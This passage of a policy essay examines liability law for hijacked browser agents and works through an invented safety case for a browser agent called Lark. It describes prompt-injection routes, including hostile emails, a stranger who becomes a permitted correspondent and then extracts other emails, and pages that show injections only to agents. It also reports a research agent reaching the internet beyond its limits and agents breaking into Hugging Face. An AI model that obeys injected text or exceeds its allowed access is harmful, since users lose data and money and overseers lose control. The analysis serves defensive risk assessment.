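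The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the agent is a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

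Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different for an agent whose maker's servers contact the website directly. A court might therefore treat OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers, differently from its Chrome extension, which works in the user's browser, even though both could run the same model.

In the ruling, the judges wrote that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence). The case also didn't involve a hijacked agent. Treating the user as the one accessing Amazon makes sense when the user has asked for a product, but that reasoning doesn't settle who should pay when a hostile page has redirected the agent.

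Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman compares the Amazon case with Ticketmaster's 2007 suit against RMG. In Goldman's reading, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and kept helping them, for example by routing their requests through many internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman therefore expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users. He expects the maker to become legally responsible for what the agent does at some point, which is still undefined.

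Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach with an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint.

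Contract law could still give Amazon what it wants. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important ruling under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban against hiQ.

Users may also be liable, because they have agreed to Amazon's terms. The appeals court noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating customers' access through those terms. In September Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and showed Muse users a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Someone who sends Claude to a shop that bans agents may be breaking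 the shop's terms, and Anthropic makes Claude's users responsible for respecting any limits a website places on automated access.

Goldman sees no easy answer. People can't read the terms of every site their agent might visit, but Amazon had told Perplexity plainly that it did not want Comet in its store.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The suit alleges public nuisance and deception (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It will test whether a firm that makes and runs agents is liable for harm to outsiders.

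### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Perplexity is therefore the provider of Comet, although it rents most of its models, and an employer that gives Comet to its staff is a deployer. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of deployer, so someone who uses Comet at home to sort personal email has none of a deployer's duties.

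Under the Act, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are providers of both the model and the browser agent, so they have to meet both sets of duties. The Act's definition of a "downstream provider", a firm that builds a system on a model, includes firms that use their own model.

When one firm provides a model and another builds on it, the EU AI Act requires the provider to give the other firm documentation of what the model can and cannot do. This duty addresses part of the responsibility gap between them. When one firm does both, the information only has to reach another team. The Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office supervise an AI system when the same firm developed its underlying general-purpose model, so a single regulator can examine both.

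The EU AI Act explicitly requires systems to resist manipulation by outsiders when they are put to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A browser agent does not become high-risk merely by reading email. The Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, though anyone can complain to the authorities. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

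### The new rules on defective products

Injured people in the EU may get more from the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them. Browser agents change every few weeks, so lawyers will probably argue about which update brought an existing agent under the revised directive.

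Under the revised directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. The directive's introductory recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. If a defect let a hostile email take over the agent, the firm could not reduce its share by blaming whoever wrote the email. It also could not rely on the $100 minimum or any other cap in its terms, because the directive forbids manufacturers to limit this liability by contract.

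A firm could still point to the user's own conduct. Courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by not installing a security update. Approving a clearly suspicious request might also count as fault. The firm's safety advice would matter as evidence of what it had told the user to do. But under the recitals, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, so Anthropic could not defeat a claim merely by showing that it had advised against opening sensitive accounts.

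The hardest issue is whether a hijacking proves that the agent was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the firm presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and which cybersecurity rules apply. OpenAI wrote that its ultimate goal is for people to trust its agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", but the same post says that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. A firm could use such statements to argue that nobody was entitled to expect an agent that resists every attack.

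A claimant would probably have a stronger case arguing that the product lacked a hard limit than that the model made a mistake. Comet could open private files on the user's computer until Perplexity blocked that access, and an ordinary user might reasonably expect that a calendar invitation could not cause this. It is much harder to say how many cleverly written emails a model should resist.

The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The firms will find it difficult to use this defence for prompt injection in general, since they have been publishing warnings about such attacks for more than a year. It might work for a new technique, but it would weaken once the technique became known, because the test also covers knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example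 by supplying updates.

The directive's biggest gap is in the kinds of damage it covers. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. Companies cannot claim. The rules apply roughly as follows to losses that a hijacked browser agent could cause.

| What the agent does | Covered by the directive? | Other possible source of compensation |
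|---|---|---|
| Sends a user's tax documents to an attacker | No, a leak alone does not count | Data protection law |
| Orders goods for the attacker | No, the loss is purely financial | The card issuer, or a contract claim |
| Deletes a user's family photos | Yes, if a defect caused it and the user cannot restore them for free | A contract claim |
| Deletes a company's servers | No, companies cannot claim | A contract claim |

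Most attacks that researchers have demonstrated on browser agents leaked information, so they would fall outside the directive even if the defect was clear. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may help with leaks. It allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation does not escape liability just because an outsider stole the data. The claimant must still show that the organisation broke the law, for example through inadequate security. It is also uncertain whether the agent's maker would be legally responsible for every document in a user's mailbox.

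### What firms must report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could eventually give claimants better evidence. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The Act's main security requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027.

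The attacks that Zenity, LayerX and Brave demonstrated would not have triggered these deadlines, because the researchers used test accounts and the duty to report requires reliable evidence of malicious use. How the rule applies to a model that follows a hostile email is also untested. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a firm would struggle to exclude prompt injection by calling the agent's behaviour intended. But a firm that has no fix to release might not file the final report for a long time.

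### Suing one firm or two

If Comet is hijacked and deletes someone's family photos after 9 December, that person can sue Perplexity as the manufacturer. If the rented model was defective and made Comet defective, they can also sue the model's supplier as the maker of a component. Each firm would then be liable for the whole loss, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. Having separate firms supply the model and the product may therefore help the person who lost the photos, because the second firm would have to pay if the first could not.

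Integration helps claimants more with proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. An integrated firm has the test results for both the model and the harness, along with any records it kept of the agent's reasoning and actions. Perplexity may have only some of this for a rented model, and the claimant would have to seek the rest from a supplier that may blame Perplexity's harness. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, which would reduce the disadvantage of having the evidence split between two firms.

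An integrated firm may still be able to blame another company. Anthropic could blame Google if Chrome had failed to isolate a page, or a supplier such as Arkose, whose CAPTCHA was part of the ShadowPrompt flaw. Under the directive, Anthropic would still owe the user full compensation if its own product was defective, but it could then try to recover some of that from the other company.

The directive doesn't protect someone in the United States whose agent leaks a tax return, and the firm's terms may cap any contract claim at a few hundred dollars. A shop that ships goods on a hijacked agent's order may be worse off, because it usually has no contract with the agent's maker and, as a company, cannot claim under the directive. If the customer disputes the charge after the parcel has left, the shop may lose both the goods and the payment.

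## What would a safety case for one of these products have to argue?

A court deciding whether a hijacked browser agent was defective would have to ask how safe people were entitled to expect it to be. A safety case would give the firm's own answer and the evidence for it. No maker of a browser agent appears to have published a safety case.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI researchers took up the idea seriously in 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) described how a developer could argue from evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

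Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model can't do the harmful thing, while in a control case the developer shows that safeguards will prevent it even though the model is capable of it. A browser agent needs something like both. OpenAI could have made an inability case about downloads for Atlas, which could not download files. If an agent can send email, the firm needs a control case showing that safeguards will stop it from sending emails it shouldn't.

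Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Safety cases for AI tend to rely on tests of a finished model. A case written that late can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision someone has already made. This criticism suggests that a browser agent's developer should decide which accounts and actions the agent needs before measuring how often attacks succeed.

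Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have also traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases. A browser agent needs both kinds of reasoning. Past failures are a fair guide to how often a machine part will break, but attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to its models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach from training to release. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: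 training the model to behave as its developers intend, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

A browser agent would still need its own safety case, because the harm it can do depends on its permissions and the user's logins as well as on the model.

### An invented product

The following safety case is for Lark, an invented browser agent with a million users. An equally invented firm trains the model, writes the harness and makes the browser. The numbers in the case's claims are assumptions, though roughly in line with published test results.

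Lark's top claim is that, for 90 days after release, prompt injection will cause serious harm at a rate of no more than 100 incidents per million users per year. The claim applies only under these conditions:

- **Sites:** Lark works on one webmail service and 50 named shops.
- **Actions:** Lark may read mail, draft replies, fill a shopping cart and, with the user's approval, reply to people already in a conversation or place one order a day of up to $100. Code blocks everything else, including attachments, downloads, new recipients and changes to account settings.
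- **Serious harm:** This means that private information reaches someone the user did not choose, that the user loses money and can't get it back, or that someone else takes over an account.
- **Version:** The claim covers one version of the model, one of the harness and one of the browser.

Such detail is normal in a safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, recommends that the top claim specify the versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. Without these limits, Lark's firm would be making a claim about the whole web.

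Five smaller claims support the top one:

1. **Model resistance:** The model follows at most 4% of the injections it reads.
2. **Detection:** Screening and a check on each action stop at least 90% of the attacks that the model follows.
3. **Action limits:** Code prevents serious harm in at least 95% of the hijackings that remain.
4. **Monitoring:** The firm notices at least half of all serious incidents within an hour.
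5. **Response:** Within another hour, the firm can switch off sending and buying for every user.

The claims about resistance, detection and limits produce an estimate of the risk. Monitoring and response limit the damage if that estimate is wrong.

### Working out the risk

The expected number of serious incidents per user per year is

N × s × c

where N is the number of hostile encounters per user per year, s is the attack success rate with the safeguards on, and c is the share of successful attacks that the action limits fail to contain. Under Lark's claims, s is 4% × 10%, or 0.4%, and c is 5%.

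The best public evidence for N comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the count of roughly 11,700 pages with injections. About 2,000 of those pages came from targeted searches of other sources. The crawl of 1.2 billion addresses contained 9,676, or about one in 124,000. If Lark read 50 pages or emails a day and injections were equally common among them, a user's agent would meet about 0.15 a year. The estimate would be

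0.15 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.00003

or 30 serious incidents per million users per year, well within the limit of 100. But Lark also reads email, which the crawl did not cover. The table keeps s and c fixed and changes only N.

| Hostile encounters per user per year | Where the number comes from | Serious incidents per million users per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | The public web crawl | 30 |
| 0.5 | The most that Lark's claim allows | 100 |
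| 12 | An assumption of one hostile email a month | 2,400 |
| 52 | An assumption of one hostile email a week | 10,400 |

The top claim therefore holds only if the average user's agent meets no more than one injection every two years. If it met one hostile email a month, the action limits would have to contain about 99.8% of hijackings instead of 95%.

N is the least known of the three inputs. Khodayari and colleagues searched only for known phrases, so they would have missed injections in new wording. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and serve the crawler a harmless page.

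The crawl may also overstate the danger. Many of the injections asked for something harmless, such as random numbers or a story, and site operators had put about 81% of them on their own pages. When the researchers asked commercial models to summarise a sample of affected pages, the models followed the injected text in only 5 of 800 runs. A safety case would exaggerate the risk from ordinary web pages if it combined the crawl's count of mostly crude injections with a success rate measured on professional attacks.

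N is also changing. Google searched the same public archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were unsophisticated. If N grew by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year, from 0.15 to about 0.46. That would bring Lark close to its limit even if the product didn't change.

Published success rates vary widely too, but Lark's firm can hire better attackers and measure s again. To measure N, it would have to know how many hostile messages its own screening missed. N also tends to rise with s.

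### Evidence for each claim

The test of the model's resistance also has to measure whether the model completes ordinary tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which introduces a model for operating computers, reports an attack success rate of 16.4% on a test called RedTeamCUA. It warns that in one of the test's applications, failures to carry out an action can lower this rate even when the model has not rejected the attack. It also calls the result "not a deployment-safety guarantee", and the same is true of any such rate.

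The testers must also be at least as good as the attackers they represent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this as a separate claim in a case about users who try to get dangerous help from an AI assistant. The attackers in that example are novices with less than $30,000, and the developer can ban their accounts. Lark's attackers may be professional criminals, so its firm can't assume they are novices. They can also send a hostile email without a Lark account, so bans would protect the firm much less.

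Engineers can set action limits by working backwards from the harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes identifying hazards first and turning them into rules that the software enforces whenever the agent uses a tool. For Lark, the hazard is a tax document leaving the account, the rule is that Lark never attaches a file, and the check belongs in the function that sends mail. David C recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Engineers can simulate that attacker with a script, as in the tests of CELLMATE.

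The 5% for c still depends on what attackers choose to do. If Lark's limits block 19 of 20 ways to cause harm, an attacker who knows this will use the twentieth. For example, a stranger could start a friendly correspondence, become someone Lark may reply to, and then use an injection to ask for the contents of other emails. If every attacker did this and users approved the replies, c would be 100%, and even with N at 0.15, Lark would cause 600 serious incidents per million users per year. A careful safety case would therefore include a separate risk estimate for each action the limits still allow.

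David C also passes on a simple rule that would close this gap: when a model reads text from someone, it should keep only the privileges the firm would give that person. After reading a stranger's email, Lark could draft a reply but not send it or look up anything else. This would make Lark safer but much less useful. He adds that if a product can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Lark's firm should be prepared to reach that conclusion about email and leave it out.

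Monitoring can test the whole estimate against real use. If the true rate were exactly 100 incidents per million users per year, the chance of none in T years of individual use would be

e^(−0.0001 × T)

which falls to 5% when T is about 30,000. A million users would provide that much experience in 11 days. Lark's firm could then reject a rate of 100 or more with 95% confidence, but only if it would have noticed every incident. If it noticed half, it would need 22 days. If it noticed one in ten, it would need 110 days, longer than the case remains valid. Many victims of a leak never find out, so the firm's ability to notice incidents matters more here than the number of users. Attackers usually need several attempts, and David C suggests looking for their failed ones, which Lark's blocked actions would record.

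Sudden campaigns also don't show up in an average. If one widely sent email caused 20 serious incidents an hour, it would use up Lark's allowance for the year in five hours. It would cause 14,400 incidents in a month, the placeholder Clymer and colleagues use for the time a developer needs to correct a problem.

A firm can detect a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it, as OpenAI was in September. Its monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research agent had reached the internet, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Lark's firm would need a similar switch for a product in a million people's browsers, and regular drills to show that it works.

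### The same case with two firms

Suppose instead that one firm provides Lark's model and another makes everything else. The provider can claim that its model follows at most 4% of injections in the provider's own test. The deployer has to make the top claim, because only the deployer knows which sites and actions Lark allows.

OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This is sensible, but it doesn't require anyone to test those systems together.

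In Lark's estimate, the provider reports that the model follows 4% of attacks, and the deployer finds that its detector misses 10% of a different set. Multiplying these gives the right value for s, 0.4%, only if the detector also misses 10% of the attacks the model follows. Those may be the most plausible emails in the set, which a detector is also more likely to miss. If it misses half of them, s is 2%, and the estimate with N at 0.15 rises from 30 incidents to 150. The case would fail even though both firms had reported their results correctly. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) makes the general point that diverse evidence need not be independent.

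An integrated firm can run both layers against the same attacks and measure s directly. Two firms could also do this, but they would have to agree to it. The table compares what the two versions of the case rely on.

| The case relies on | Separate provider and deployer | Integrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use being the one in the test | A contract term, or an assumption | Evidence from its own release records |
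| The test using the product's harness | Evidence only if the deployer runs the test | Evidence |
| The detector catching attacks that fool the model | Evidence only from a joint test | Evidence |
| A quick repair to the model | A contract term, or an assumption | Evidence from drills |
| The number of hostile messages | An assumption | An assumption |
| Websites not adding new ways to buy or send | An assumption | An assumption |
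| Other extensions not giving the agent orders | An assumption, unless the deployer makes the browser | An assumption, unless it makes the browser |
| Other firms' agents refusing a hijacked agent's requests | An assumption | An assumption |
| Users reading what they approve | Partly evidence, from user studies | Partly evidence, from user studies |

A firm that builds both the model and the harness can produce evidence about the model and its connection to the harness, where it would otherwise have to rely on assumptions. It still has to rely on assumptions about outsiders. Lark's firm also owns the browser, so it could stop extensions from changing the pages that Lark trusts. Anthropic would need Google's help to make that part of the case for Claude in Chrome.

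A firm may also be able to produce evidence without having done so. Outsiders found the fault in Google's Gemini panel before Google did, even though Google owned every part involved. On the other hand, a deployer with a good contract could fill most of the gaps in its column. The deployer would need test results from its own harness, notice before the model changes, permission to retest and a deadline for repairs.

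### When to reopen the case

Traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes, and browser agents have neither. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that a case for an AI agent keep track of the agent's authority, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would invalidate the argument. For Lark, any of these events would reopen the case before the 90 days are up:

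- The firm changes the model, the harness, the browser or Lark's permissions, or the system starts passing some requests to an older model.
- One of the 50 shops adds a new way to place an order, such as a shopping assistant that accepts typed requests.
- The firm connects Lark to another of its products.
- An outsider shows that web content can make Lark cause a serious harm, whether or not the firm classifies the report as a vulnerability.
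- An attack works on another product that uses the same model.
- Screening finds more than 0.5 injections per user per year.
- The firm confirms more than four serious incidents in a month, since the top claim allows about eight and the firm expects to notice only half.

Reopening the safety case has to change what the product does straight away. Lark's firm could switch off the affected action until it has tested it again. After a new kind of attack through email, users would lose automatic replies for a few days but could still use the agent to shop. Without such a rule, the firm would keep the product running on an argument it knew was out of date.

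Firms update browser agents every few weeks, so some of these events would happen that often, and people could hardly rewrite a long document each time. The firm would have to automate most of the tests and record which claims depend on which results, so that a change to the shopping list, for example, doesn't require new tests of the email limits. This is easier for an integrated firm because it knows about its own updates in advance, though it doesn't have that advantage with changes at the 50 shops.

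### Who checks the firm's work?

The main objection to an integrated safety case is that one firm makes every judgement. Lark's maker would design the attacks, grade the results, decide when a test had become too easy, classify reports from outsiders, and accept the remaining risk on behalf of users who had never seen the calculation. Anthropic gave good reasons for retiring its old browser test and explained what replaced it. A less open firm could retire a test because the results had become embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

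Writing a safety case might even make the problem worse. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to show that Lark is safe will probably look less hard for reasons why it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that writing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a good answer if someone can delay the release based on that evidence.

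When the provider and deployer are separate firms, the deployer has a reason to doubt the provider's figures, since its own customers will complain if they are wrong. But both firms want to sell the product, and a deployer that can't see how the provider ran a test may just repeat the result.

Sharing a model is another kind of concentration. If Lark's firm uses closely related models to plan actions, screen pages, check actions and write the test attacks, one blind spot could make all four fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure. The same blind spot could also affect every other product that uses the model. Separating provider from deployer does not solve this, because most agents use models from the same three firms.

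Defenders of integration can reply that outside testers, bug bounties, audits and published rates could provide independence without a second firm in the supply chain.

Outside testing looks most promising, but it depends on access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (2026) that the access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.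 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Testing Lark would require less access than that. An outside team would need working copies of the product, permission to attack them repeatedly, and the right to publish. The team could also keep some attacks secret, as Apollo did with Claude Code. Reading the firm's internal messages would be more useful for checking whether anyone had ignored a bad result.

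Bug bounties bring in more attackers, and Google runs one for its AI products. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer also buys working attacks on the black market once the expected attackers could afford them. The price is some evidence of how hard the product is to attack. But the firm usually decides which reports qualify for a bounty, and a programme that excludes prompt injection would produce little evidence for Lark's top claim.

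Auditors could check whether the firm's tests support its claims, if they agreed on what a good test looks like. OpenAI supports two California bills that might help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Published rates let outsiders follow a product over time, as long as the firm keeps running the old test alongside the new one and also reports false alarms.

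These measures could supply independent evidence for most of Lark's claims, but they would not settle who decides whether a report reopens the case, or whether 100 serious incidents per million users is acceptable. OpenAI keeps comparable decisions in-house. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, but an internal safety group settles disagreements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees that group, according to 日本時事新聞. Lark's firm could commit in advance to letting an outside panel classify reports and approve which tests are retired. The acceptable rate of harm is harder to delegate, because a testing company has no more right than the firm to choose it for users. In Britain's nuclear industry, a public regulator assesses the operator's safety case, but no regulator appears to do this for browser agents.
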